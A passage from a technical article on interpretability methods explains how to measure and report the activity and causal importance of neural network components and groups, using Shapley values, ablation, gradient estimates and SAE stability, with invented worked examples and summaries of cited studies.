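where $x$ here is the vector entering the weight matrix. It measures how strongly the input interacts with the subcomponent, whatever happens afterwards. The factor $\lVert \vec{u}_c \rVert$ is there because doubling $\vec{v}_c$ and halving $\vec{u}_c$ leaves the subcomponent unchanged but would double the dot product.

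The two definitions give different results for one subcomponent of a query matrix, which helps determine the earlier tokens that a position attends to. This subcomponent has a large activation on most copula verbs, such as "is", "was" and "seems", but its causal importance is high mainly when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is a problem". After "she" or "they", it is usually unimportant despite its large activation. A query changes attention only when it matches a key at an earlier position. The two key subcomponents that best match this one respond to words such as "it" and "there", so in "she was" there is usually no such key to match.

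The subcomponent responds on "she was", but the output doesn't depend on it, so whether it counts as active depends on which score is used. The first three scores in the table measure the subcomponent's response, and the last three measure or estimate the output's dependence on it.

Other networks show the same gap. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the attention heads in a model of gene activity in cells by how well they recovered known regulatory links between genes. Removing 20 random heads harmed the model's predictions more than removing the top-ranked ones. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) attribute the gap to later processing, which can transform a unit's signal so much that its activity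 poorly predicts its contribution.

A component can have a low net contribution because its positive and negative effects downstream cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, trained small networks on handwritten digits and chose a neuron that was very active on pictures of a 3 but contributed little to the network's score for "3". They divided its effect among 16,384 paths to the output. Individual paths carried about as much positive and negative influence as when the neuron had a large net effect, but the two nearly cancelled.

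### A worked example

In this invented example, six components form three groups of two, and we look at one input. All six count as active.

- Group A has two redundant members. Removing either costs nothing, and removing both raises the loss by 4.
- Group B has two members that need each other. Removing either one, or both, raises the loss by 3.
- Group C has the largest activations, but it writes in a direction that nothing later in the network reads. Removing it costs nothing.

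The groups don't affect one another, so removing all six components costs 7.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of members active | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean standardised activation | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Sum of single ablations | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Loss when the whole group is ablated | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Total causal importance (ideal estimate) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of the members' Shapley values | 4 | 3 | 0 |

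Group C ranks first by activation, which means it responds most, but this ranking is a poor guide to what the output depends on.

Removing components one at a time misses A, because either member can perform the function without the other. It counts B twice, because removing either member loses the same 3. The sum of 6 is close to the true total of 7 only because these two errors nearly cancel.

Total causal importance is higher for B than for A because it counts the members that must be kept, not the damage caused by removing them. An ideal estimate would mark both members of B as needed but only one member of A, and the example doesn't determine which one.

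Scoring each member by how much it reveals about the answer makes the opposite mistake on A. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that two identical neurons would both get high scores, although either could replace the other. Two neurons can also be informative only in combination.

### Shapley values

The last row of the table comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ components, and let $v(S)$ be the loss recovered by having only the components in $S$ intact, compared with having none. In the example, $v(N) = 7$. The Shapley value of component $i$ is

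$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{\lvert S \rvert!\,(n - \lvert S \rvert - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The formula gives the average fall in loss when component $i$ is restored, if all components start removed and return one at a time. The average is taken over every possible order. In A, the loss falls by 4 when the first member returns and doesn't change when the other does. Each member is first in half of the orders, so each gets 2. In B, the loss falls by 3 only when the second member returns and completes the pair, so each gets 1.5. The members of C get 0.

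Ghorbani and Zou (2020) argue for this rule in *Neuron Shapley* because it is the only way to divide the whole performance that gives nothing to a component that never matters, gives equal amounts to interchangeable components, and stays consistent when performance measures are added together. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) proves that adding components that never matter leaves the values of the others unchanged, so including C did not affect the other components' values.

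A Shapley value is an average over situations, so it may not describe the one an investigator cares about. Each member of A has a value of 2, but removing it causes no drop if the other is present and a drop of 4 if the other is gone. Most of the situations in the average are also badly damaged networks that nobody would run. Deleting a component from the intact model is a more direct test of whether it is safe to delete.

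Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing its neuron 0 hardly affected the score, yet that neuron had the highest Shapley value across combinations of removals. They also found that removing a larger part of the network can do less damage than removing a smaller part within it. Cutting only neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, but removing the whole neuron, including that connection, did no visible harm.

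In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) calculated Shapley values for all 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model, on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. Removing one expert in an early layer lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing all seven others in its layer made no significant difference. On school mathematics problems, removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high contributor lowered it by about as much.

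The drawback is the amount of computation, because $n$ components have $2^n$ combinations. For 256 experts that is about $10^{77}$, so investigators sample random orders of the components instead. In a network with 2,976 filters, Ghorbani and Zou needed around 100,000 samples per filter. When they sampled only the filters that might still belong in the top 100, most filters needed fewer than 10,000.

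Calculating Shapley values for whole groups takes much less computation than calculating them for individual components. Ten groups have only 1,024 combinations, few enough to test them all. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats an attention head's query, key and value channels as three players and divides the head's importance among them exactly, using eight combinations.

### Why group scores need not add up

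The effects of ablating each whole group in the example add up to 7, the effect of removing everything, only because the redundancy and the dependence both fall inside groups. If the two members of A were put in separate groups, the total for the same network would drop to 3, because removing either member alone has no effect. Splitting B instead would raise the total to 4 + 3 + 3 = 10.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues give a small network in which readers can check this by hand. For inputs $p$ and $q$, its output is $p + q - pq$. Each input has a direct path to the output and another through a unit that computes the product. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Removing each of the four paths in turn and adding up the effects gives 0, because the product is subtracted twice. Keeping each path alone and adding up the effects gives 2, because the product never appears. The four Shapley values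 add up to 1, which equals the output.

Shapley values always add up to the whole effect, whether they are computed for components or groups. If any other ablation score adds up to more or less than the whole effect, that is a sign that groups interact, not necessarily that there is a mistake.

### Estimating effects from gradients

An exact ablation needs a new run of the network for every removal, while a single backward pass gives gradients for every component at once. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, write the two side by side:

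$$\Delta_i = F(\vec{e}_i) - F(0), \qquad \hat{\Delta}_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(0).$$

$t_i$ is how far component $i$ has moved from its present activation (0) to its activation on a contrasting prompt (1), and $\vec{e}_i$ is the full move of component $i$ with the others unchanged. The gradient is the slope at the start of the move, so when we use it for the whole move, we assume that the slope stays constant.

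In the worked example, let the variables $\alpha_1, \alpha_2$ for A and $\beta_1, \beta_2$ for B be 1 when a member is intact and 0 when it is removed. The recovered loss is then

$$F = 4\big[1 - (1 - \alpha_1)(1 - \alpha_2)\big] + 3\,\beta_1 \beta_2.$$

In the intact network, the slope for $\alpha_1$ is $4(1 - \alpha_2) = 0$ and the slope for $\beta_1$ is $3\beta_2 = 3$. Gradient attribution therefore gives A 0 and B 6, repeating the errors of single ablation. The answer improves if the slope is averaged while all the members rise together from 0 to 1:

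$$\int_0^1 4(1 - s)\,ds = 2, \qquad \int_0^1 3s\,ds = 1.5.$$

These are the Shapley values. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues use the same kind of average, changing the input in small steps from a baseline to its actual value. The match with Shapley values depends on the formula being multiplicative, and they warn that it doesn't hold for networks in general.

Gradient-based estimates can be far off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components and found an $R^2$ of 0.27, with estimates about twice as large as the measured effects. Estimates can also be too small when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. The gradient is then near zero because a tiny change barely shifts the attention, even though a large change could redirect it completely. *AtP* (2024) reduces this error by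 recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

In a test on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. In two larger models, corrections learned from a few exact measurements reduced the error in average effects on factual questions by 75% to 79%. The researchers caution that accurate estimates for single components don't establish the effect of changing several together. Gradient scores are a good way to find groups of components worth ablating, but measuring a group's effect still requires ablating it.

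### Making scores comparable

A raw reading means little without a baseline. A standardised activation compares it with the inputs used to compute $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a component has a raw reading of 4 on a piece of code. If its readings on general web text have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its standardised activation is 4. If the baseline is instead other code, with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, its standardised activation is 0.5. The web-text score is high largely because the input is code, so the comparison with other code is the one that shows whether this piece is unusual.

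Standardising also favours components that are rarely active. If a component is off most of the time and on at a fixed level for a fraction $p$ of baseline tokens, its standardised activation when on is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - p}{p}}.$$

If a latent is scored as on or off and is on with probability $p$, its z-score when on is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 32 when $p$ is 0.001. In a group of 20 latents with $p = 0.001$, a single active one raises the group's mean to about 1.5. Reporting the share of active latents alongside the mean shows when only a few of them account for a high score.

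Subtracting the baseline will make a function in constant use look inactive. The two subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues linked to previous-token attention are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so their scores will be near zero almost everywhere, even though the model needs them.

Ablation scores have a baseline too: the value that replaces the removed activation. Ghorbani and Zou use a filter's average output instead of zero, so that later layers still receive a signal of normal strength. The choice of baseline can affect the size of scores more than their ranking. When Liu, Ganguli and colleagues changed the baseline in a model of the retina from the average image to a plain grey one, the ranking of paths hardly changed (a correlation of 0.96), but the ratio of the paths' gross influence to their net effect rose from 6.2 to 8.2.

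Group size matters because sums grow with the number of members. Dividing by the number of members removes that growth but not the difference in noise. If members vary independently, an average of 0.3 is 3 standard deviations above normal for a group of 100, but only 0.6 for a group of 4. Real members are rarely independent, so it is safer to standardise the group's own score $s_G$ against its scores on the baseline inputs:

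$$z_G(x) = \frac{s_G(x) - \mathrm{mean}(s_G)}{\mathrm{sd}(s_G)}.$$

Random groups of the same size, drawn from the same layers, show what the procedure would give for a group with no function.

Scale also differs between layers. The residual stream often gets longer from layer to layer, and most transformers rescale it before it enters each block. An addition of length 5 is a quarter of the length of a stream of length 20, but 2.5% of one of length 200. Dividing a group's contribution by the length of the stream at that layer makes early and late groups easier to compare. Bushnaq and colleagues standardised attention scores within each head before comparing them for a similar reason. Each head converts its scores to attention weights separately, so the raw scores of different heads are on different scales.

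Finally, a report usually combines the scores from all of a text's tokens into one number. If a group scores 10 at one token and 0 at the rest, the mean is 1 in a ten-token prompt and 0.01 in a thousand-token document, while the maximum is 10 in both. The mean suits functions that stay active throughout a text, such as keeping the output in French, and the maximum suits brief ones, such as triggering a refusal. However, the maximum tends to rise with length even when the function is inactive. For independent readings from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 1.5 over ten tokens and 3.2 over a thousand. Readings at neighbouring tokens are usually similar, so the rise will be smaller in practice, but the maximum of a long document should still be compared with maxima from documents of similar length.

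### Percentages and their denominators

The statement "30% of the model's activity is planning" could mean that 30% of the planning group is on, that 30% of all active components belong to it, that it supplies 30% of what the model writes to the residual stream, or that removing it causes 30% of the damage that removing everything would. These percentages can all differ. In the worked example, group A accounts for 21% of the standardised activation, 33% of the causal importance, 57% of the loss from ablating everything, and 0% of the summed single ablations.

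The same difficulty affects real counts. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, 205 subcomponents are in use at a typical position. That is 2.1% of the live subcomponents, but only 0.5% of all those the decomposition allowed for. The last layer contains 45% of the 205, yet these make up only 2.6% of that layer's live subcomponents.

Dividing a component's contribution by the network's total score may use a poor baseline. Fakhar and Hilgetag explain that in a network scoring 337 points, a neuron with a Shapley value of 80 accounts for a little under a quarter of the performance. But random play scores 148 points, so the network adds 189, and the neuron's 80 points are 42% of that gain.

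Shares can also exceed 100%. If two groups overlap, their common members are counted twice, and if groups push in opposite directions, each can have a larger effect than the net result. After the words "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues' model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only 150 subcomponents selected for that prediction raised the probability to 1.000, because the pruning also removed parts that favoured other words. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) mentions the same problem in circuit research: a circuit can recover more than 100% of the full model's preference for an answer, and the percentage changes with the ablation method.

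### What to report with a score

A report of an activity score should list the components in the group, the formula (including any threshold), the baseline inputs, the tokens covered and how readings were combined across them, and the denominator if the score is a percentage. To support a claim that the output depends on the group, it should also give the output measure, the replacement values, and whether the components were removed together or one at a time. Scores for random groups of components show how much of the result comes from the procedure.

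An adequate report, with invented figures, might read: "The refusal group consists of 25 SAE latents from layer 12. Its mean standardised activation over the 40 tokens of this reply was 2.1, relative to 10,000 ordinary chat replies of similar length. The same measure ranged from −0.4 to 0.5 across 100 random groups of 25 latents from the same layer. Replacing all 25 refusal latents at once with their averages over the ordinary replies raised the loss on the first word of the refusal by 1.8. Doing the same to the random groups raised it by at most 0.2."

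## When components and groups have no sharp borders

The scores described so far assume a fixed list of components, each either inside a group or outside it. This assumption can fail when a component serves several functions, when a function covers a continuous range that no single component spans, or when the list of components changes because researchers retrain the model that extracts them.

### One component with several functions

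Like most neurons and experts, some SAE latents serve several functions. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. They argue that these "dense" latents are not just by-products of training, even though SAE training favours latents that are rarely active.

To find out where dense latents come from, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues took the activations of one layer and removed the subspace that the dense latents span. This subspace contains every vector that can be made by adding multiples of their directions. They then trained a new SAE on what was left, and it had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so dense latents reflect something in the network itself.

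Many of them have recognisable functions. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others promote words that begin with a particular letter. One pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token.

Other dense latents seem to change meaning from text to text. In one text, a pair of latents tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, while in another the same pair tracked healthcare and a press conference. The researchers steered the model towards one latent of such a pair, then asked a language model to judge which latent's example passages the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs they list, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The researchers acknowledge that the latents may still have a general meaning too abstract to describe.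 If they don't, such a latent belongs to a "healthcare" group only in some texts.

Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's latent activations can't be negative, so covering both directions along one line takes two latents. A score that counts active latents counts the pair as two components, although they describe a single quantity. The difference between their activations is a better measure.

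### One function spread over a continuum

Some concepts, such as temperature and age, vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that differed mainly in one such value. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. The days of the week formed a loop. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" shifted the model's predictions gradually too, so the model seems to use these shapes.

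An SAE can represent a curve in two ways. A few latents can span the space containing the whole curve, with their strengths changing along it, or many latents can each cover a short stretch, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. The SAEs they examined mixed the two, so the curve was hard to recognise from any single latent.

Tiling can make a fully engaged function look almost inactive. Suppose ten latents each cover five degrees of temperature. A prompt about one temperature activates one or two of them, so only 10% to 20% of the group is active. They are also rarely active together, so clustering by shared activity could put them in different groups. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for latents that tend not to be active together as well as latents that do.

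In a LessWrong post, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for latents that are active on the same tokens in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair of latents by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. Most latents were independent, but a small fraction formed clusters. One cluster contains a latent for "some of" and a latent for "all of". Both are active on phrases in between, which neither latent's label describes. These phrases shift from "many of" to "almost all of" as the first latent weakens and the second strengthens.

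The clusters were smaller and rarer in wider SAEs. Clarke and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that researchers can interpret most latents of a large SAE one at a time. But tiling could produce the same result, with a wider SAE dividing the same continuum into finer pieces. It has room for a separate "many of" latent, for example, which would rarely need to be active with another.

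It is unclear how many latents large SAEs use for such pieces. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) derives conditions under which extra latents would be used for common continua instead of rarer features, but it is not known whether real SAEs meet those conditions. In toy data where both a feature's strength and its value varied, SAEs did not tile the continuum, and extra latents soon stopped helping.

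### The list depends on how it was made

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members can be divided further). They tested whether SAE latents are complete and atomic.

SAE stitching tests whether a small SAE is complete by adding a latent from a larger one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In GPT-2, added latents tended to help when their cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) In one SAE, 657 of the 1,536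 latents had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure". So besides describing some features coarsely, small SAEs miss others entirely.

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the directions of 49,152 latents. It approximates each direction as a sum of about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another.

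Composite latents like this one can arise because training penalises an SAE for using many latents at once, so enlarging its dictionary can combine features as well as split them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE can describe every coloured shape using six latents with two active at a time, or using nine latents, such as one for "blue square", with only one active at a time. A large enough SAE therefore tends to learn the nine, even though the network has no "blue square" feature.

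Training an SAE also doesn't produce a unique set of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired up the latents of two SAEs, once by the directions the latents read and once by the directions they write. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared between SAEs with about 32,000 latents for the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% between SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B.

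Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different random seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE is therefore likely to miss functions that another would find.

The fraction of latents shared across seeds depends heavily on the training settings. Paulo and Belrose found that it falls as the dictionary grows or as more latents are active at once, and rises with longer training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable across seeds when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could.

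Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and used a looser definition of a match, based only on the directions that latents write. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many latents reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

The unstable latents had little effect individually. Removing them from the SAE's reconstruction increased GPT-2's loss far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. The unstable latents were also active less than half as often, so a group for a rare function could consist largely of them even though they hardly affect the average loss.

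Gerasimov and colleagues think that training with different seeds often produces different axes for the same region of activation space. Bhalla and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a curve can be tiled in many equally valid ways. In artificial data with known features, the SAEs recovered the right subspace but not the individual features. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one SAE also spanned much the same subspace as those of another. Much of that overlap would be expected by chance, because the unstable latents have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace that large.

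### Evidence for stable parts

Most of this evidence comes from SAEs, so the instability might come from the SAEs rather than the network. Parameter decomposition gives some support to this view, since the number of subcomponents in use hardly changes when more are available. Bushnaq and colleagues also compared small and large decompositions. In a small transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in a larger transcoder, which suggests that they had split, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents in parameter decomposition.

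However, subcomponents may rarely have multiple matches partly because they have few close matches at all. The comparison required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and between runs with different seeds, the best match for a subcomponent's writing direction averaged 0.48. That average was 0.13 before training, and 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. Parameter decomposition therefore finds a stable number of parts, but not the same parts each time. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

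Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make a stronger case for fixed parts. They assume every representation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list of "atoms". They then prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE recovers the most common atoms first and more of them as it gets larger.

A small vocabulary might have a single word for a tree beside a pavement. Describing a tree on its own would then take that word plus another meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work at least as well and are useful in more situations. The same pressure works against combined latents like "blue square", provided that researchers allow a suitable number of latents to be active at once.

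The theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on two embedding models (models that turn a text into a single vector):

- Many features of a small SAE should persist in all larger ones. About 70% of the features in SAEs with some 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.
- SAEs trained on different kinds of text should share features. Between 26% and 59% were shared, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.
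- Broad features that disappear through splitting should return in still larger SAEs. This happened in some cases, and the largest SAEs were the best at recovering both broad and narrow features in hierarchies such as places and species.

These results show that much of the list is reproducible, but about 30% of the features had no lasting match. In the theory, each feature has a single direction, which doesn't fit the curves that Bhalla and colleagues found. The tests also didn't cover models that generate text. Still, the findings fit together reasonably well if SAEs have a stable core of common features and a remainder that changes with the settings. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently active latents were the ones that recurred in every SAE.

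### What splitting does to a score

In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose one latent contributes the vector (4, 0) to the residual stream. A larger dictionary replaces it with two latents that contribute (2, 1) and (2, −1), each of length $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.24$.

| Score | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active latents | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of the lengths | 4 | 4.47 |
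| Length of the summed vector | 4 | 4 |

The network hasn't changed, so a score meant to describe it shouldn't change either. Only the length of the summed vector meets this requirement. Investigators comparing results from different dictionaries should therefore add the contributions before measuring the length. The effect of ablating the whole group is also unchanged, because removing both new latents still removes (4, 0).

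This works only if the group contains both pieces. An investigator who finds just the (2, 1) latent gets a score of 2.24, and ablating that latent leaves (2, −1) behind. Investigators have to rebuild groups for each new dictionary rather than carry them over by matching single latents.

### Graded membership

Instead of placing each component inside or outside a group, an investigator can give it a membership weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1. The mean standardised activation and the size of the summed contribution then become

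$$\frac{\sum_i m_i z_i}{\sum_i m_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Big\lVert \sum_i m_i a_i \vec{d}_i \Big\rVert,$$

where $z_i$ is the component's standardised activation and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings.

In an invented example, three components have weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.1 and standardised activations of 2, 1 and 5. If the group includes every component with a weight above 0.5, its mean activation is 1.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 adds the third component and raises the mean to 2.67. The weighted mean is $(2 + 0.6 + 0.5)/1.7 \approx 1.82$ and needs no cut-off.

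Ablation can also be graded, by replacing each activation $a_i$ with $(1 - m_i)\,a_i + m_i b_i$. If a component's weight $m_i$ is 0.6, its activation moves 60% of the way to its inactive value $b_i$.

The weights can come from independent component analysis (ICA), which gives each component a weight for each source. With a localizer, an investigator can repeat the selection on random subsets of the inputs and use the fraction of runs that select a component as its weight. The ICA weight estimates how strongly a component takes part, while the localizer weight estimates how confident we can be that it belongs. A component that responds strongly but noisily could have a high ICA weight and a low localizer weight.

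A fixed weight does not suit latents whose function depends on the text, like the casino and healthcare pair. One would have to estimate their weights separately for each text, or leave them out and report the omission.

### Groups defined as regions

A group can also be a subspace instead of a list of components. Let the columns of a matrix $V$ be $r$ perpendicular directions of length 1, let $h$ be the residual stream vector, and let $\mu$ be its average on baseline inputs. The activity score is

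$$s_V = \lVert V^{\top}(h - \mu) \rVert.$$

Any set of perpendicular axes for the same subspace gives the same score, so the score is unaffected when two seeds differ only in their axes for that subspace.

Investigators still have to choose the subspace carefully. In the splitting example, the original latent spans a line, but its two replacements span the whole plane. An unrelated contribution of (0, 3) would score 0 on the line and 3 in the plane. As long as the two replacements activate together in the same proportion, their sum stays on the line. Using the main directions along which the group's summed contribution varies is therefore safer than using everything its members span.

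Large subspaces also get high scores by chance. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random vector has on average $r/d$ of its squared length inside a given subspace of $r$ dimensions. The right baseline for a subspace's score is therefore the scores of random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, assign a function to a region of this general kind. The function is holding concepts in a form that the model can put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

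$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

which is the average effect of a small change at position $t$ on the final residual stream at that position and later ones. They average over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream along the direction for "lightning" makes the model more disposed to say "lightning", now or later.

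There are more tokens than dimensions, so the subspace spanned by these directions may include every vector in the stream. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of all weighted sums of at most $k$ of the directions, with no negative weights. They usually set $k$ to 25 or less and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

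In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's internal vector for each concept into a J-space part and a remainder, then tried to swap the chosen item for a different one using one part at a time. The J-space part holds only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at equal strength. Swapping the remainder had no effect when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

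Some of this advantage is built in, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on the model's words. It is more informative that the region also matters for work the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that the model still conversed normally when researchers blocked its J-space but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. The border is still blurred, because it depends on $k$ and the method covers only single-token concepts, but moving it slightly is unlikely to close the gap between 59% and 5%.

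### Reporting a range

An investigator can repeat a measurement with several seeds, dictionary sizes and cut-offs, report the lowest and highest results, and keep only the conclusions that hold throughout. The settings should be fixed in advance, so that nobody can drop an inconvenient one afterwards. These invented results come from measuring a "legal language" group with three seeds and two dictionary sizes:

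| Proposed conclusion | Range over six measurements | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts score higher than recipes | Difference of 1.2 to 1.9 | Yes |
| Contracts score higher than court rulings | Difference of −0.3 to 0.4 | No |
| The group has about 40 members | 22 to 95 members | No |
| About 30% of the group is active on contracts | 11% to 48% | No |

*PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve equations from physics, with three SAEs for each network. Matched latents from different SAEs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable across networks trained from different seeds. This comparison is between networks, so it doesn't directly show that the measure is unaffected by retraining the SAE.

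Repeated measurements are informative only if they are independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Latents in different layers may therefore be similar partly because of the shared seed. Changing the seed can't reveal a bias common to all SAEs, such as the preference for "blue square" latents. Repeating the measurement with a different kind of component, such as neurons, is a stricter test.

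When training several SAEs would take too much compute, statistics from a single SAE can help identify the latents that are likely to recur. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* combines six such statistics into a prediction that ranks a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. When several SAEs are available, researchers can pool their latents. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the latents that recurred most often and trained briefly from that starting point. The resulting SAE was the same size as the originals and more stable, and it reconstructed activations almost as well.

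### Is there anything to measure without discrete parts?

A sceptic could object that every activity score depends on a list of components. If the network doesn't determine that list, the score reflects the investigator's choice of components rather than the network.

The number of active latents, the share of a group that is active, and the number of functions a clustering method finds can all change while the network stays the same. A report should not present any of these scores as a property of the network alone.

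Other quantities don't depend on the list this way. Geographers may disagree about how many mountains a range contains and where each begins, but they can agree on which of two places is higher. In the splitting example, the summed contribution is (4, 0) under both dictionaries, so removing it changes the network's output by the same amount. A difference between contracts and recipes that appears with every seed and dictionary size is also hard to attribute to any one dictionary.

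The objection holds when different reasonable choices of components give opposite results, as they do for contracts and court rulings in the invented table. The investigator then hasn't measured a difference between the two and should say so.

Functions also lack sharp borders, but investigators can define a function by its inputs and outputs before choosing any components. Experiments can then determine whether a group's score follows that function, even if another group's score would follow it equally well.

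## Testing whether a group does what its label says

A label such as "closes brackets" implies several predictions. The group's score should rise wherever a text needs a closing bracket, ablating the group should leave brackets open, and amplifying it should make the model close them too early. The table lists the main tests of such predictions, roughly from weakest to strongest evidence.

| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure can mean besides a wrong label |
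|---|---|---|
| The group responds to new examples | The first result was not an accident of the original examples | The new examples don't require the function |
| It responds to the function in an unfamiliar form | The group tracks the function, not one format or vocabulary | The model uses other components for that form |
| Ablating it does more harm than ablating matched random groups | The output depends on these components in particular | Other components compensate |
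| Ablating it harms its own function more than others (specificity) | The harm is not just general damage | The other tasks also use the function |
| A second group shows the opposite pattern (double dissociation) | The two functions don't simply need different amounts of one resource | The functions share components |
| Its activations are enough to produce the behaviour (sufficiency) | The group supplies what the rest of the network needs | The group is missing some members |
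| Amplifying it has the predicted effect | The group can drive the behaviour | The activations left their natural range |

### New examples and unfamiliar forms

Testing a group on new examples mainly guards against luck, since a "group" can be selected even from noise. The new examples often come from the same source as the old ones, so a group selected using brackets in Python code could pass by responding to Python rather than to brackets. Such a group is less likely to pass a test on brackets in formulas or ordinary prose.

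*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of attention heads whose removal gives a language model symptoms of aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. It ran the search once with a task about Cinderella and once with a task about a sandwich. Of 18 sets, only one produced its target impairment on both tasks. The sets from the two tasks usually shared more heads than chance would predict, but removing only the shared heads never produced the impairment on either task. Labels for most of these sets should therefore name the task as well as the impairment.

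### Harm beyond general damage

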